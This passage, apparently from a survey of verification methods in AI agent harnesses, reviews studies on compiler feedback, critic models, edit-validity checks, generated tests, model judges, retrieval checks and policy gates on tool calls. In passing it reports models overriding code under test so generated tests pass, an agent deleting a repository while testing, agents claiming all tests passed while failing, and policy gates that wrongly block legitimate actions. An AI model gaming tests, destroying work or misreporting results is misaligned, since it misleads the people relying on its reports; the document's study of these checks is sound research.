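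As in most of the puzzle experiments, detailed feedback may help little more than simply telling the model that its answer is wrong. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) tested models on Java programs with planted faults. The models repaired 94% of the compiler faults when they saw the compiler's message and 92% when told only that the code was wrong. For logical faults, they repaired 82% when they saw test output and 86% when told only that the code was wrong. These were small faults in short exercises, and a model that knows there is an error can often find it by rereading. Detail helps more when the model cannot work out the alternatives itself. In text-based games, *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) found that listing the commands allowed at the point of failure worked much better than a raw error message, while giving only the location of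 the error was not enough.

### Compiling every edit

Agents with access to a compiler do not always use it. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) ran three open models on repair tasks in C, C++ and TypeScript. Depending on the model, 24% to 37% of the attempts that produced a patch introduced a compiler error along the way, and 30% to 74% of those still had one at the end. In 17% to 38% of the attempts that ended with errors, the agent had broken a file and never compiled it afterwards.

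The Trellis system sends code to the compiler while the model is still writing it. When the compiler reports an error, Trellis returns to an earlier point in the edit and has the model continue from there. If further attempts seem unlikely to be worthwhile, it gives the agent the error message. It also allows some errors, because an agent may reasonably call a function in one file before defining it in another.

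| Model | Files that compile | Tests passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 84.4% → 94.9% | 61.2% → 68.0% | 11.2% → 12.6% |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 88.4% → 93.9% | 65.8% → 68.9% | 21.6% → 21.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.3% → 98.9% | 73.4% → 75.4% | 31.3% → 32.6% |

The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary harness, in which the agent could compile whenever it chose, and the second is for Trellis. The gains in the first two columns are statistically significant, but those in the last are not. A program that doesn't compile fails every test, so fixing the compile errors usually lets it pass some. Solving a task requires passing all of its tests, and most of the unsolved tasks had faults that a compiler cannot detect.

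### Seventeen ways to organise checking

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (October 2026), the broadest comparison so far, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested 17 designs with seven coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. They used about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks such as rewriting a COBOL program in Python. They planned three runs of each task per model and design. Automatic graders scored the results, though SWE-bench's tests have defects.

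Without any special design, the agents rarely checked their work as they went. On Terminal-Bench, only 6.2–13.6% of turns with a file edit were followed by a recognised checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. Including checks made in the same turn as the edit raises the range to 7.3–16.5%. The count may miss unusual ways of checking, but too many edits had no recognised check for this to explain them all.

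The designs fall into four groups:

- Initial instructions tell the agent at the start to run its work and read the real output.
- Reminders repeat this during the task, either after each edit or every few turns, up to four times.
- Completion gates act when the agent tries to finish, or in some versions when 80% of the time has gone. Some ask it to reread or run its work. Others announce that an automated check has found the task incomplete.
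- Independent review gives the task and the agent's changes to a second model, the critic, which starts with an empty context and can run commands in the agent's workspace. The agent then receives any objections and revises.

For each group of designs, the table shows the range of average gains in percentage points. The average baseline was 55.1% on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Costs are multiples of the cost without the design.

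| Group | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (2 designs) | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders (3) | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates (8) | 0.7 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76 for rejections | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56 for rejections |
| Independent review (4) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

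The announcement that the task had failed an automated check was a fixed message, sent without running any check. It was still the most effective kind of gate when it came early, with gains of 6.0 and 6.2 points. When it was sent in the user's name, agents typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps and changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. A request to reread the changes led to only four to six more steps and gained less than one point. An untrue rejection can therefore produce useful work, but it is inefficient because agents with correct answers have to keep working too.

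Review cost less partly because output from the critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, costs $1.19 per million tokens, compared with $5.37 for the two largest Qwen models in the trial. This price advantage depends on which coding model the critic is paired with, since output from the coding model DeepSeek V4-Flash costs only $0.30.

### Models that got worse

Many individual scores fell, which the averages don't show. Ten of the 13 designs without a critic lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's score on Terminal-Bench, by up to 8.3 points. DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 10.7 points there when a gate prompted it to run its work, and DeepSeek V4-Pro lost 9.2 on SWE-bench when a gate prompted it to reread its changes. Putting the initial instruction in the user's message instead of the system prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven models on SWE-bench.

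Review also lowered some scores, though by smaller amounts. GLM-5.2 fell by 3.4 points on SWE-bench under one review design, and V4-Flash fell by 3.4 under another. Review raised Kimi's SWE-bench score by 13.8 to 20.7 points, although Kimi had done badly with most other designs.

The checks caused some of the losses. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to set up a server that publishes two branches of a repository. Qwen3.7-Max passed this task without an instruction to test its work. With the instruction, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that published the branches. It rebuilt the repository but still failed. On the same task, Kimi ran deployment tests after a gate reopened its work and left the test content on the published branches. Tests that change the work need to run on a copy or have a reliable way to restore the original.

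The figures for individual models are also noisy. Each is based on about 90 runs, so a single run changes the score by more than a point. All 17 designs raised both Qwen models' scores on Terminal-Bench. Even asking the model to reread its changes, one of the weakest designs on average, added 10.7 points to Qwen3.8-Max's score. A baseline that was low by chance would produce this pattern. The researchers also chose the tasks partly by how often models solved them, so the gains may differ on the full benchmarks.

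### What the critic added

The critic was a language model that could run code. No design used a critic that could only read or left the decision to a fixed program, so the study supports independent review and code execution only in combination. It does not show that deterministic checks alone would have produced the same gains. The critic's verdict was also not binding, because after one objection the harness accepted the agent's next submission without a second review.

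The case studies show what the combination can do. One task asks for a regular expression (a search pattern) that finds dates on lines containing an internet address. In the baseline run, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote its own tests and reported that all 39 had passed, but it failed the grader. In the reviewed run, the critic tried a line in which the date came before the address. The pattern missed the date, and the agent corrected the pattern and passed. In the COBOL task, Qwen3.7-Max had compared its Python version with the original on several transactions. The critic tried one that took an account below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original's unsigned field leaves out, and this broke the record's format.

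In both cases, the decisive evidence was a command that anyone can rerun, but a model had to come up with the input. A harness could save such an input as a permanent test, which would make later checks for the same fault deterministic.

Additional review brought smaller gains. In a separate series on Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7% with one review at $0.47 per run, 65.6% with two rounds at $0.61, and 66.1% with four rounds at $0.77. When the agent received objections from four critics together, accuracy was 65.8% at $0.62. This cost less than four rounds because the agent revised once instead of after every round. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

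### Checks before an action takes effect

Compilers, tests and critics examine work that already exists. A harness can also check an action before carrying it out. Suppose that an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but something has added a line near the top since the agent read it. The tool overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. If the agent quotes the old code instead, the tool can refuse when the quotation does not match exactly one place:

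```python
def apply_edit(text, old, new):
    if text.count(old) != 1:
        return None            # missing or ambiguous: refuse
    return text.replace(old, new)
```

In *Look Before You Leap* (September 2026), Althoubi measured how often edits result in silent failures, his term for actions that take effect in the wrong place without an error message. He prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and specified the correct result of each in advance. He then wrote the edits in several formats and changed the files by reindenting code or by adding and deleting lines.

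| How the edit identifies its target | Applied correctly | Silently misapplied |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to a quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff, with surrounding lines as context | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

These figures are for files that had changed. The tool refused nearly all the remaining edits, so the agent could try again. In unchanged files, every format in the table worked. Replacing a whole function by name failed silently in 12.7% of cases even in unchanged files, because some files contain two functions with the same name. Silent failures from choosing the closest match rose to 39% when an edit had several parts with less quoted code in each.

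Althoubi's own tool first looks for a unique match, either exact or ignoring spacing. If it finds none, it accepts an approximate match only if that match is at least 90% similar and at least 20 points ahead of the next best. Otherwise it refuses. It silently misapplied one diff in 8,320 trials, when a standard patching program placed the diff at a shifted location.

However, the tool also rejects many good edits. In changed files, it applied 51% of single edits correctly and rejected nearly all the others, while the closest-match method applied about 97.7% correctly and 2.3% incorrectly. The tool therefore rejects roughly 20 good single edits for each corruption it prevents. For edits in several parts, it rejects at most about three good edits for every two corruptions it prevents.

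After a refusal, the agent usually needs one more step to reread the file and quote the current text. A misapplied edit may waste hours if nobody notices it. The cautious setting therefore suits projects with few tests, while applying edits to the closest match may be acceptable where a thorough test suite runs after every change. The total time lost depends on how often files change between reading and editing, which the experiment does not measure. Althoubi tried only nine edits and 42 commands written by a real model, and all were valid.

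He applied the same idea to shell commands, using 9,930 examples for 482 tools. Checking the syntax and whether the program exists rejected no valid commands and caught half of the invalid ones, a share that reflects the benchmark's equal mix of four error types. Also checking each option against the tool's help text raised detection to 95.8%, but it flagged 10% of valid commands because the help text was incomplete or hard to parse. Ignoring the most ambiguous kind of option cut false alarms to 7% without reducing detection. The whole check typically took under three milliseconds once the help text was in memory. None of these checks can detect a logic error in an edit made in the right place, or a valid command that deletes the wrong directory.

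### Choosing among programs with generated tests

Tests can also be used to choose among several programs for the same task. If no tests exist, the model can generate them, but they may be wrong. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared generated tests with tests from the benchmarks. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small coding model from 2024, wrote 50 programs per task. For generated tests, the researchers used a rule called CodeT, which looks for groups of programs that pass the same tests. They then used separate, hidden tests to check whether the chosen program was correct.

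| Benchmark | 7B, one attempt | 7B, best of 50 by generated tests | 7B, best of 50 by public tests | 32B, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% | 56.6% |

Generated tests brought the small model's accuracy close to that of a model more than four times its size. On BigCodeBench, though, they raised accuracy by only 7 points, compared with almost 22 for the benchmark's tests. The public tests for the first two benchmarks are the original ones, which Stroebl and colleagues had shown to accept some wrong programs. The extra attempts can add little time, because a processor can generate several programs at once. With public tests, the uncompressed 7B model made eight attempts 1.3 to 5.9 times as fast as the 32B model made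 one on the same hardware, and was about as accurate or better.

To explain the remaining loss of accuracy, Galanti and colleagues generated 500 programs per task and separated three causes of failure. First, sometimes none of the programs is correct, as happened on 57% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Second, correct and incorrect programs sometimes give identical results on every generated test, so no rule that uses only those results can tell them apart. This lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.6 points across the benchmarks, with the largest loss on BigCodeBench. Third, the rule can select an incorrect program even when the tests distinguish it from the correct ones, which lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 7.7 points.

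Newer models still depend on a good rule for choosing among the programs they generate. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) tested three such models, including GPT-OSS-120B, each of which wrote ten programs and ten test suites per task. CodeT and a rule based on how many tests a program passes clearly beat a random choice, but the gain varied greatly from rule to rule. Agreement between programs and tests is also weak evidence when one model writes both, because it can misread the specification the same way in each.

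Generated tests can also contain hallucinated constraints. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that between 14% and 22% of tests generated by four models from 2025 wrongly asserted behaviour the model had made up. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found only 40–50% of generated tests usable. In several cases, when a test failed, the model added new classes to override the code under test instead of correcting the test, which can let the test pass without exercising the real program.

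Writing tests for a large existing project is harder still. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates tests that a small Qwen3 model wrote for real software issues. After ordinary training, the model wrote tests that rejected 59% of wrong patches and accepted 44% of correct ones. If these are treated as rates for individual patches, τ is 0.44 and f is 0.41, so a pass is almost no evidence that a patch is correct. Training on tests selected because they separated good patches from bad raised the rejection rate for wrong patches to 64% and the acceptance rate for correct ones to 50%. If half of a model's patches were correct, about 59% of those that passed these improved tests would be correct.

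Running code can help even when nothing checks the model's final answer. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), a small model invented practice problems related to a hard programming problem, each with a reference program whose outputs served as the expected results. Training on these practice problems raised the model's average accuracy on the hard problems by 35 points. The method failed on problems the original model almost never solved.

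### The case for model judges

If generated tests are this unreliable, a good model judge might do better. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge's verdict leaves out information contained in the probabilities behind it. A judge that scores runs from 1 to 5 may give two runs a 5, even if it assigned that score a probability of 0.9 for the first run and only 0.6 for the second, with the remainder on 4. The paper's method instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, so the first run gets 4.9 and the second gets 4.6.

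The full method uses a 20-point scale, three separate criteria, eight repetitions and a tournament between candidates. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task, and the judge, a much weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose one. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect choice would have reached 92.1%, so the judge captured 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among one run each from three different models and reached 78.2%. The three models averaged 76.1% and the best scored 76.8%, while a perfect choice would have reached 84.4%.

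The judge is less accurate than these results may suggest. When it compared a successful run with a failed one, it ranked the successful run higher in at most 78% of cases. Averaging the probabilities removed the ties, which had made up 27% of comparisons, but turned some of them into mistakes. In 100 comparisons of one pair, the ordinary judge gave 88 ties and never ranked the wrong run higher. With averaging, the judge ranked the right run higher 77 times and the wrong one 23 times.

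*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy et al., 2026), an outside test of the method on three runs per task across all of SWE-bench Verified, found smaller benefits. MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 75.5% to 75.9% at 3.5 times the cost, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 4.19 times the cost. Each model judged its own runs, so a separate judge might have done better.

Their own system uses a small trained model to score each action that the agent proposes. The system generates alternatives and chooses among them only when the score is low, which happens in fewer than 4% of steps. It reached 77.2% with MiniMax and 74.3% with DeepSeek, at 1.09 and 1.13 times the cost, excluding the cost of running the small model. The DeepSeek result is better evidence, because the researchers set the score threshold for MiniMax using 202 of the 500 test tasks but did not tune it for DeepSeek.

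| Method | Extra cost | Main errors | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before an edit or command | Milliseconds, plus retries after refusals | Refuses valid actions | Whether the action is valid and reaches its target |
| Generated tests | Several programs and the tests to compare them | Wrong expectations, or tests that right and wrong programs both pass | Behaviour on the inputs tried |
| Critic that runs code | 0–25% on average | Misses faults, and the agent may repair them badly | Any requirement the critic can try out |
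| Judge choosing among finished runs | About 3.5 to 4 times the cost of one run, for three runs | Prefers the wrong run in over a fifth of mixed pairs | Any requirement, including ones no program can test |

A judge that needs several complete runs costs more than a critic that reviews one, although the two were tested on different tasks and models. Choosing among runs also cannot help when all of them are wrong. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes a method that uses the judge's findings to write new candidates. This method beat selection alone in nine of 16 settings.

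Judges can assess a wider range of tasks than test suites can. Kwok and colleagues used the same method on agents working with medical records, where it raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3%, and on videos of robots, where no test suite exists. The method needs only a set of criteria, not new checking code for each task.

These results show that judges can improve a choice between finished answers, but not that a judge can decide whether to release an answer at all. The tournament always submits a winner, even for the 7.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks on which all five of GPT-5.5's runs were wrong. A minimum score might allow it to abstain, but the scores are only weak evidence of failure. The judge's score rose almost as steadily during failed runs (average rank correlation between score and step of 0.77) as during successful ones (0.85). By contrast, a failing test proves that the program is wrong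 if the test's expected result is correct.

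## Pilots and production reports on retrieved facts and records

An agent that answers from web pages, documents or a database can't test its answer by running it, as a coding agent can with a program, but the harness can compare the answer with the source records. The evidence on such checks comes from one small pilot, some benchmarks, and companies' accounts of their own systems. Those accounts often lack a comparison group.

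### What code can test in a retrieved answer

Suppose a user asks what a company paid for a repair between March and June. The agent finds an invoice and returns its identifier, a quotation from it, the individual charges and their total. The harness can test all four:

```python
def check_answer(ans, invoices, first_day, last_day):
    inv = invoices.get(ans["invoice_id"])
    if inv is None:
        return ["no such invoice"]
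    failures = []
    if not ans["quote"] or ans["quote"] not in inv["text"]:
        failures.append("quotation not found")
    if not first_day <= inv["date"] <= last_day:
        failures.append("outside the date range")
    if sum(ans["charges"]) != ans["total"]:
        failures.append("charges do not add up")
    return failures
```

The function catches an invented invoice number or a misquoted line. It must reject an empty quotation explicitly, because Python treats an empty string as a substring of every string.

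An answer can pass all these tests and still be wrong. The invoice may contain a mistake, or the quotation may have nothing to do with the repair. If the agent overlooks one charge and adds up the rest, its total still matches its own list and passes the arithmetic test. The function should instead compare the agent's total with the one on the invoice. Nothing on this invoice would reveal a second invoice for the same repair.

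Many production systems check only a record's form, using a schema that lists the required fields and their types. Fronset's *Schema Filling and Fact Extraction Need Different Models and Checks* points out that a list with a missing or wrong fact fits the schema as well as a correct list does. Fronset, which sells access to models, scored the best model at 10.0 out of 10 for filling in a schema and 7.69 for extracting individual facts.

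*Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) argues that the hard part of many web searches is finding all the candidates, and that filtering them is easy. A report that an agent applied every filter therefore doesn't show that its list is complete. In *BenchMeUp* (2026), search agents collect material for software benchmarks, and each agent must supply a script that verifies that a candidate exists before the candidate joins a shared pool. The script can keep out invented records, but the pool may still lack real ones that every agent missed.

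### A pilot on four-hop questions

In September 2026, Afoud and Wu reported a pilot of their design on questions that take four lookups in a row. In one, the agent must name the son of the Italian navigator who explored a continent's east coast for England. The only clue to the continent is that Ignacio Esparza was born there. The agent had one tool to search 20 paragraphs, about four of them relevant, and another to read them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, filled every role in all five versions of the system.

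| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Code checks, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Code checks and planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Code checks, planner and model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The code checks mostly tested the form of the answers. They rejected empty answers, tool errors and answers of the wrong type, such as a place in reply to a "who" question. An optional check tested whether the answer appeared in the retrieved text.

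The ten runs per version were two passes over the same five questions. The version with checks and no planner gave the same results in both passes, so its eight correct answers came from answering four of the five questions correctly twice. Afoud and Wu also report identical passes for the version with checks and a planner, but it gave only one correct answer in ten runs, and identical passes would produce an even number.

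For the two versions without checks, the second pass had no step limit. All ten of those runs repeatedly called the same tool until the model provider cut them off. That left only five runs per version that the researchers could score, and all of them ended at the 12-step limit without an answer.

The code checks rejected 24 answers, and in eight cases the agent then gave a different answer that passed. Model judges rejected three answers, which led to one such correction. Running the code checks required no extra model calls. A new answer counted as a correction if it passed, whether or not it was right. The checks also acted on intermediate answers, and a wrong one could pass easily. On the navigator question, the planner version correctly found Esparza's birthplace but then named the wrong navigator and went on to James Cook. Both were people named in the text, so every check passed.

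Loop controls may explain much of the improvement. The versions with checks also blocked repeats of an identical tool call, stopped after repeated unreadable output, and shortened long search results. The plain agent's main fault was repeating the same call, which the first control prevents without checking any answer. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the checks from that of the loop controls. The pilot covered only 47 runs on five questions with one model, so it suggests only that checks and loop controls together help a weak agent to answer, or to stop for a stated reason.

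The pilot also does not measure how many wrong final answers the checks would let through, because no version gave a wrong final answer. In informal runs with larger models, agents did give fluent wrong answers, and a model judge rejected some that had passed every code check. During development, the judge also flagged an agent's answer that was just a literal "...", which all seven answer checks had accepted. Three added lines of code caught that fault from then on.

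### Lists that must meet conditions

Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues (2023), in *KITAB*, asked GPT-4 for lists such as all of Toni Morrison's books first published between 1970 and 1980. The results are too old to show what current models can do, but they clearly separate the error of listing books that break the condition from the error of leaving out books that meet it.

| What GPT-4 received | Listed books not by the author | Listed books that broke the condition | Matching books it found | Fully correct lists |
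|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 26% | 24% | 24% | 8% |
| All the author's books as well | 0% | 21% | 70% | 31% |

Giving GPT-4 all of an author's books stopped it from inventing titles, but it still filtered the books badly. Of the books it listed, 69% broke the condition when titles had to end in a certain letter, and 10% did when the condition was about publication year. GPT-4 made no mistakes about years when it judged one book at a time.

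One line of code can test either condition. Running that line on GPT-4's answers would remove the 21% of listed books that broke the condition, but it could not restore the 30% of matching books that GPT-4 left out. Running it on the full list of the author's books would fix both faults, and the model would only have to translate the question into a filter. Abdin and colleagues noted that code could handle some of the conditions, but they did not test this because they wanted to measure the model's own ability. Other conditions are harder to code. The researchers used a commercial language service and GPT-4 to label titles that contain a person's name.

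*Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) tests one part of such a system, a filter that uses a database of biomedical facts. Because the database is incomplete, the filter removes a candidate answer only if the data show that it breaks a condition, and it separately measures how many conditions the data confirm. The researchers simulated the candidates by adding wrong answers to the complete set of right ones. A real search agent might miss some right answers, so the test does not show how well one would do.

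*MACS* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that turns a customer's requirements into database filters. The catalogue's brand field sometimes contains "New" or "Recertified", so the system also searches product titles to catch excluded brands that a filter on that field can miss. If fewer than three products remain, it drops optional requirements in order of importance and tells the customer which ones. It never relaxes a price limit or a brand exclusion. It is also supposed never to return an empty list, but this is possible only if at least one product in the catalogue meets those two conditions.

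If a model writes the database query, the query itself needs a check, since it may run without error but answer a different question. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests two ways to catch this. One translates the query back into ordinary language and compares it with the request. The other runs the query on small made-up inputs, like a unit test. These methods flagged 64% of a strong generator's errors, which let the system abstain instead of returning a wrong result. The researchers also used the methods to audit well-known benchmarks and found that more than two-thirds of the generator's apparent failures came from wrong labels.

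### Financial rules that never ran

Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) report in *VERAFI* that a system they call verified raised accuracy on questions about company filings from 52.4% to 94.7%. Most of the gain came from replacing a model that only read retrieved passages with an agent that also had a calculator, Python and web search. The agent reached 90.4%, and adding more than 80 financial rules raised accuracy by the remaining 4.3 points.

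Those rules include definitions that code could easily enforce, such as that the current ratio equals current assets divided by current liabilities. The researchers had a model translate the rules into a formal language that a solver can read, but they put them into the agent's prompt and never ran them on its answers. If the agent ignored or misapplied a rule, no program would have stopped the answer. The 4.3 points therefore measure the benefit of better instructions.

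Even that benefit is uncertain. The questions covered filings from four companies, and a model judge scored the answers. The published success rates for document search are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests the test had about 21 questions. On a test of that size, 4.3 points is less than one question is worth.

### Company policy on tool calls

A customer-service agent can do more harm by acting than by answering. Code can check each action against company policy before the action takes effect. The usual test is τ²-bench, in which a simulated customer talks to an agent that has tools and a written policy. Its airline policy, for example, forbids changes to basic-economy bookings.

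In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn the policy into rules, then used a program to repair or remove faulty ones. A gate uses the remaining rules to allow or block each tool call. It relies on tool results and the customer's messages, never on the agent's account of them. The table shows how many calls changed data with and without the gate.

| Agent and policy | Calls that changed data | Broke a rule | Broke no rule |
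|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, airline | 353 → 116 | 234 → 3 | 119 → 113 |
| Gemma 4 26B, retail | 611 → 582 | 188 → 40 | 423 → 542 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, airline | 413 → 28 | 359 → 2 | 54 → 26 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much legitimate activity remained. With Gemma, the gate removed nearly all violations on the airline tasks and left almost as many permitted calls as before. With Llama, permitted calls fell by half. Both agents still became significantly more reliable at completing airline tasks, but almost half of those tasks require the agent to refuse a request, so an agent that rarely changes anything can score well.

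The violation rates also depend on how the researchers read the policy. Without the gate, 66.3% of Gemma's airline calls that changed data broke a rule, compared with 36.8% under a more permissive reading of when the customer must confirm a change.

Before the repairs, many of the rules would have interfered with legitimate actions. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, but it also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have started. Another required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status. Structural faults of this kind affected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for retail, and a program could find them by comparing each rule with the descriptions of the tools. Yu and colleagues also replayed rules on recorded conversations from an agent without the gate. In the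 domain they used for development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had completed its task.

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports much worse results for a different code guard, ToolGuard. The paper compares ToolGuard with a language model that reads the whole conversation before each change and either allows the change or tells the agent what is missing. Each figure is the share of 50 airline tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

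| Agent | No check | Code guard | Model that reads the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Some of the differences for individual agents may be due to chance. Sonnet's fall came entirely from the 26 tasks that required a change, where its successes dropped from 13 to 5. On the 24 tasks that required a refusal, its successes rose from 23 to 24. Sonnet already refused almost everything it should, so the guard could prevent few wrong actions but could still obstruct many legitimate ones.

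ToolGuard receives only the details of the proposed call. Roughly two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the booking or answered an offer of insurance. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a simpler version of their model checker, it allowed no changes in 104 runs of tasks that required one. The guard's poor results are therefore due more to missing information than to the use of code. A gate that records the customer's confirmation can check for it later, although recognising a confirmation in free text may require a model.

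Reading the conversation also takes time. Yu and colleagues' own version of the model checker made simulated conversations take 74% longer on average, while their code gate decides in microseconds. Neither team's comparison is neutral, because each tested its own system against its own version of a rival's.

Writing reliable rules takes human work as well. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses 45 rules for 43 tools. A model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. Two are stricter than the written policy, so the paper counts the calls they block separately. *Soteria* (2026) reports that writing its rules took a few hours per benchmark, and that some were corrected and others added while the results were being audited. A company deploying such a gate would have to find the same mistakes in live use.

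### Yield

Yield is the share of inputs that end in an accepted answer. A check without retries can raise the accuracy of released answers only by withholding some, so accuracy is hard to interpret without the yield.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 invoices and gets 900 right. A check accepts 95% of the correct records and 20% of the wrong ones, so it releases 855 correct records and 20 wrong ones. Accuracy among released records rises from 90% to 97.7%, but yield, the share of records released, falls from 100% to 87.5%. A person has to deal with the other 125 invoices, 45 of which the model had read correctly.

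InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* benchmarks six methods for making a model's output more reliable. Majority voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not correct wrong ones. Deterministic checks did better than paid models, but the quality of the first extraction limited the whole system's yield. The article recommends improving extraction before adding more checks, and replacing generated text with lookups where possible.

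Microsoft (2026) describes a system that uses this approach to turn logs into documents. The model only decides which section each log entry belongs in and fills in a few fields that need judgment. Ordinary code then builds each output record from the original entry and uses the entry's identifier to attach the model's decisions. The model can't alter the rest of the record because it comes from the source. The model can still put an entry in the wrong section, but anyone can trace that decision to the entry.

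Yield can be low even without a check. In a long-document benchmark by the company micro1, Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted values with 96.2% accuracy and Claude Opus 4.8 with 91.7%, but they finished only 112 and 116 of the 225 documents, respectively, mostly the shorter ones. If the unfinished documents count as failures, each model extracted fewer than half of all values correctly.

Rankings can change for the same reason. In *Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet* (2026), by the vendor Fronset, Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 9.67 out of 10 for extracting structured fields and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.54. But Qwen returned an answer on only 40% of attempts, compared with 80% for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek would usually be the better choice for unattended work.

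### Reports without a comparison group

Companies often change several things at once. *COVE* (Shrivastava and Aditya, 2026) reports on six code-based techniques at Infosys, an IT services company. Accuracy on 1,020 text examples from an internal evaluation rose from 45.2% to 82.1%, and the checking took 0.26 milliseconds per output. Some of the techniques prevent errors before the model writes anything, while others check the result, so the rise is evidence for the six together and doesn't show how much was due to checking.

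If reported errors fall after a company adds a check to a live system, the cause may be a newer model, a better prompt or an easier mix of requests in the same months. A count of rejections does not show how well the check works either, because it includes false rejections and misses false acceptances. A company can learn more by running the check for a while without enforcing it, then having people label a random sample of both the answers the check would have released and those it would have withheld. The company can then estimate accuracy, yield and both kinds of error on the same requests.

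Measuring the effect of retries requires a second group of runs, because a rejection changes what the agent does next. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent? (2026)* tests a 16-rule gate on τ²-bench this way, running the same airline tasks with and without the gate while keeping the agent, simulated customer and random seeds the same. Each group had 100 conversations with one agent and 200 with another. In a separate test on 33 cases with known verdicts, the rules got 32 right.

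## Case reports from proof and algorithm discovery

Code can check a mathematical proof more thoroughly than an invoice or a refund request, because the statement and the proof contain all the information required. AI systems have used such checks to settle famous open problems, find new constructions and write software with proofs of correctness. Most of the evidence is individual successes, with no comparison group.

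### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematical proof has to cover every case, because a false claim can pass many tests. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime holds for every whole number n from 0 to 39. It fails at n = 40, where the expression gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

A proof assistant is a program that checks such proofs. Lean, which most of the recent AI results below use, is also a programming language, and a proof in Lean is a piece of code. This one shows that 0 + n = n for every natural number n:

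```lean
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus n)
```

The first line is the statement. Lean defines addition by two rules, that m + 0 is m and that m + (n + 1) is (m + n) + 1. The case for 0 follows from the first rule, and with `rfl`, Lean confirms this by computing both sides. The last line proves the case for n + 1 from the result for n. Adding 1 to both sides of 0 + n = n gives (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1, and by the second rule the left side is 0 + (n + 1). The two cases cover every natural number.

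Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows the rules of the logic and that the steps together establish the statement. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only component that anyone has to trust, and class everything else that helps to build a proof, including code from language models, as untrusted search. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) points out that nobody needs to read a proof once the kernel has accepted it. A model can therefore make a million attempts with almost no risk that the kernel will accept an invalid proof.

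The kernel is still software, and Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false statement through. One safeguard is that anyone can export a proof and check it with a separate program, as Lean's chief architect mentions in de Moura (2026), *Lean*.

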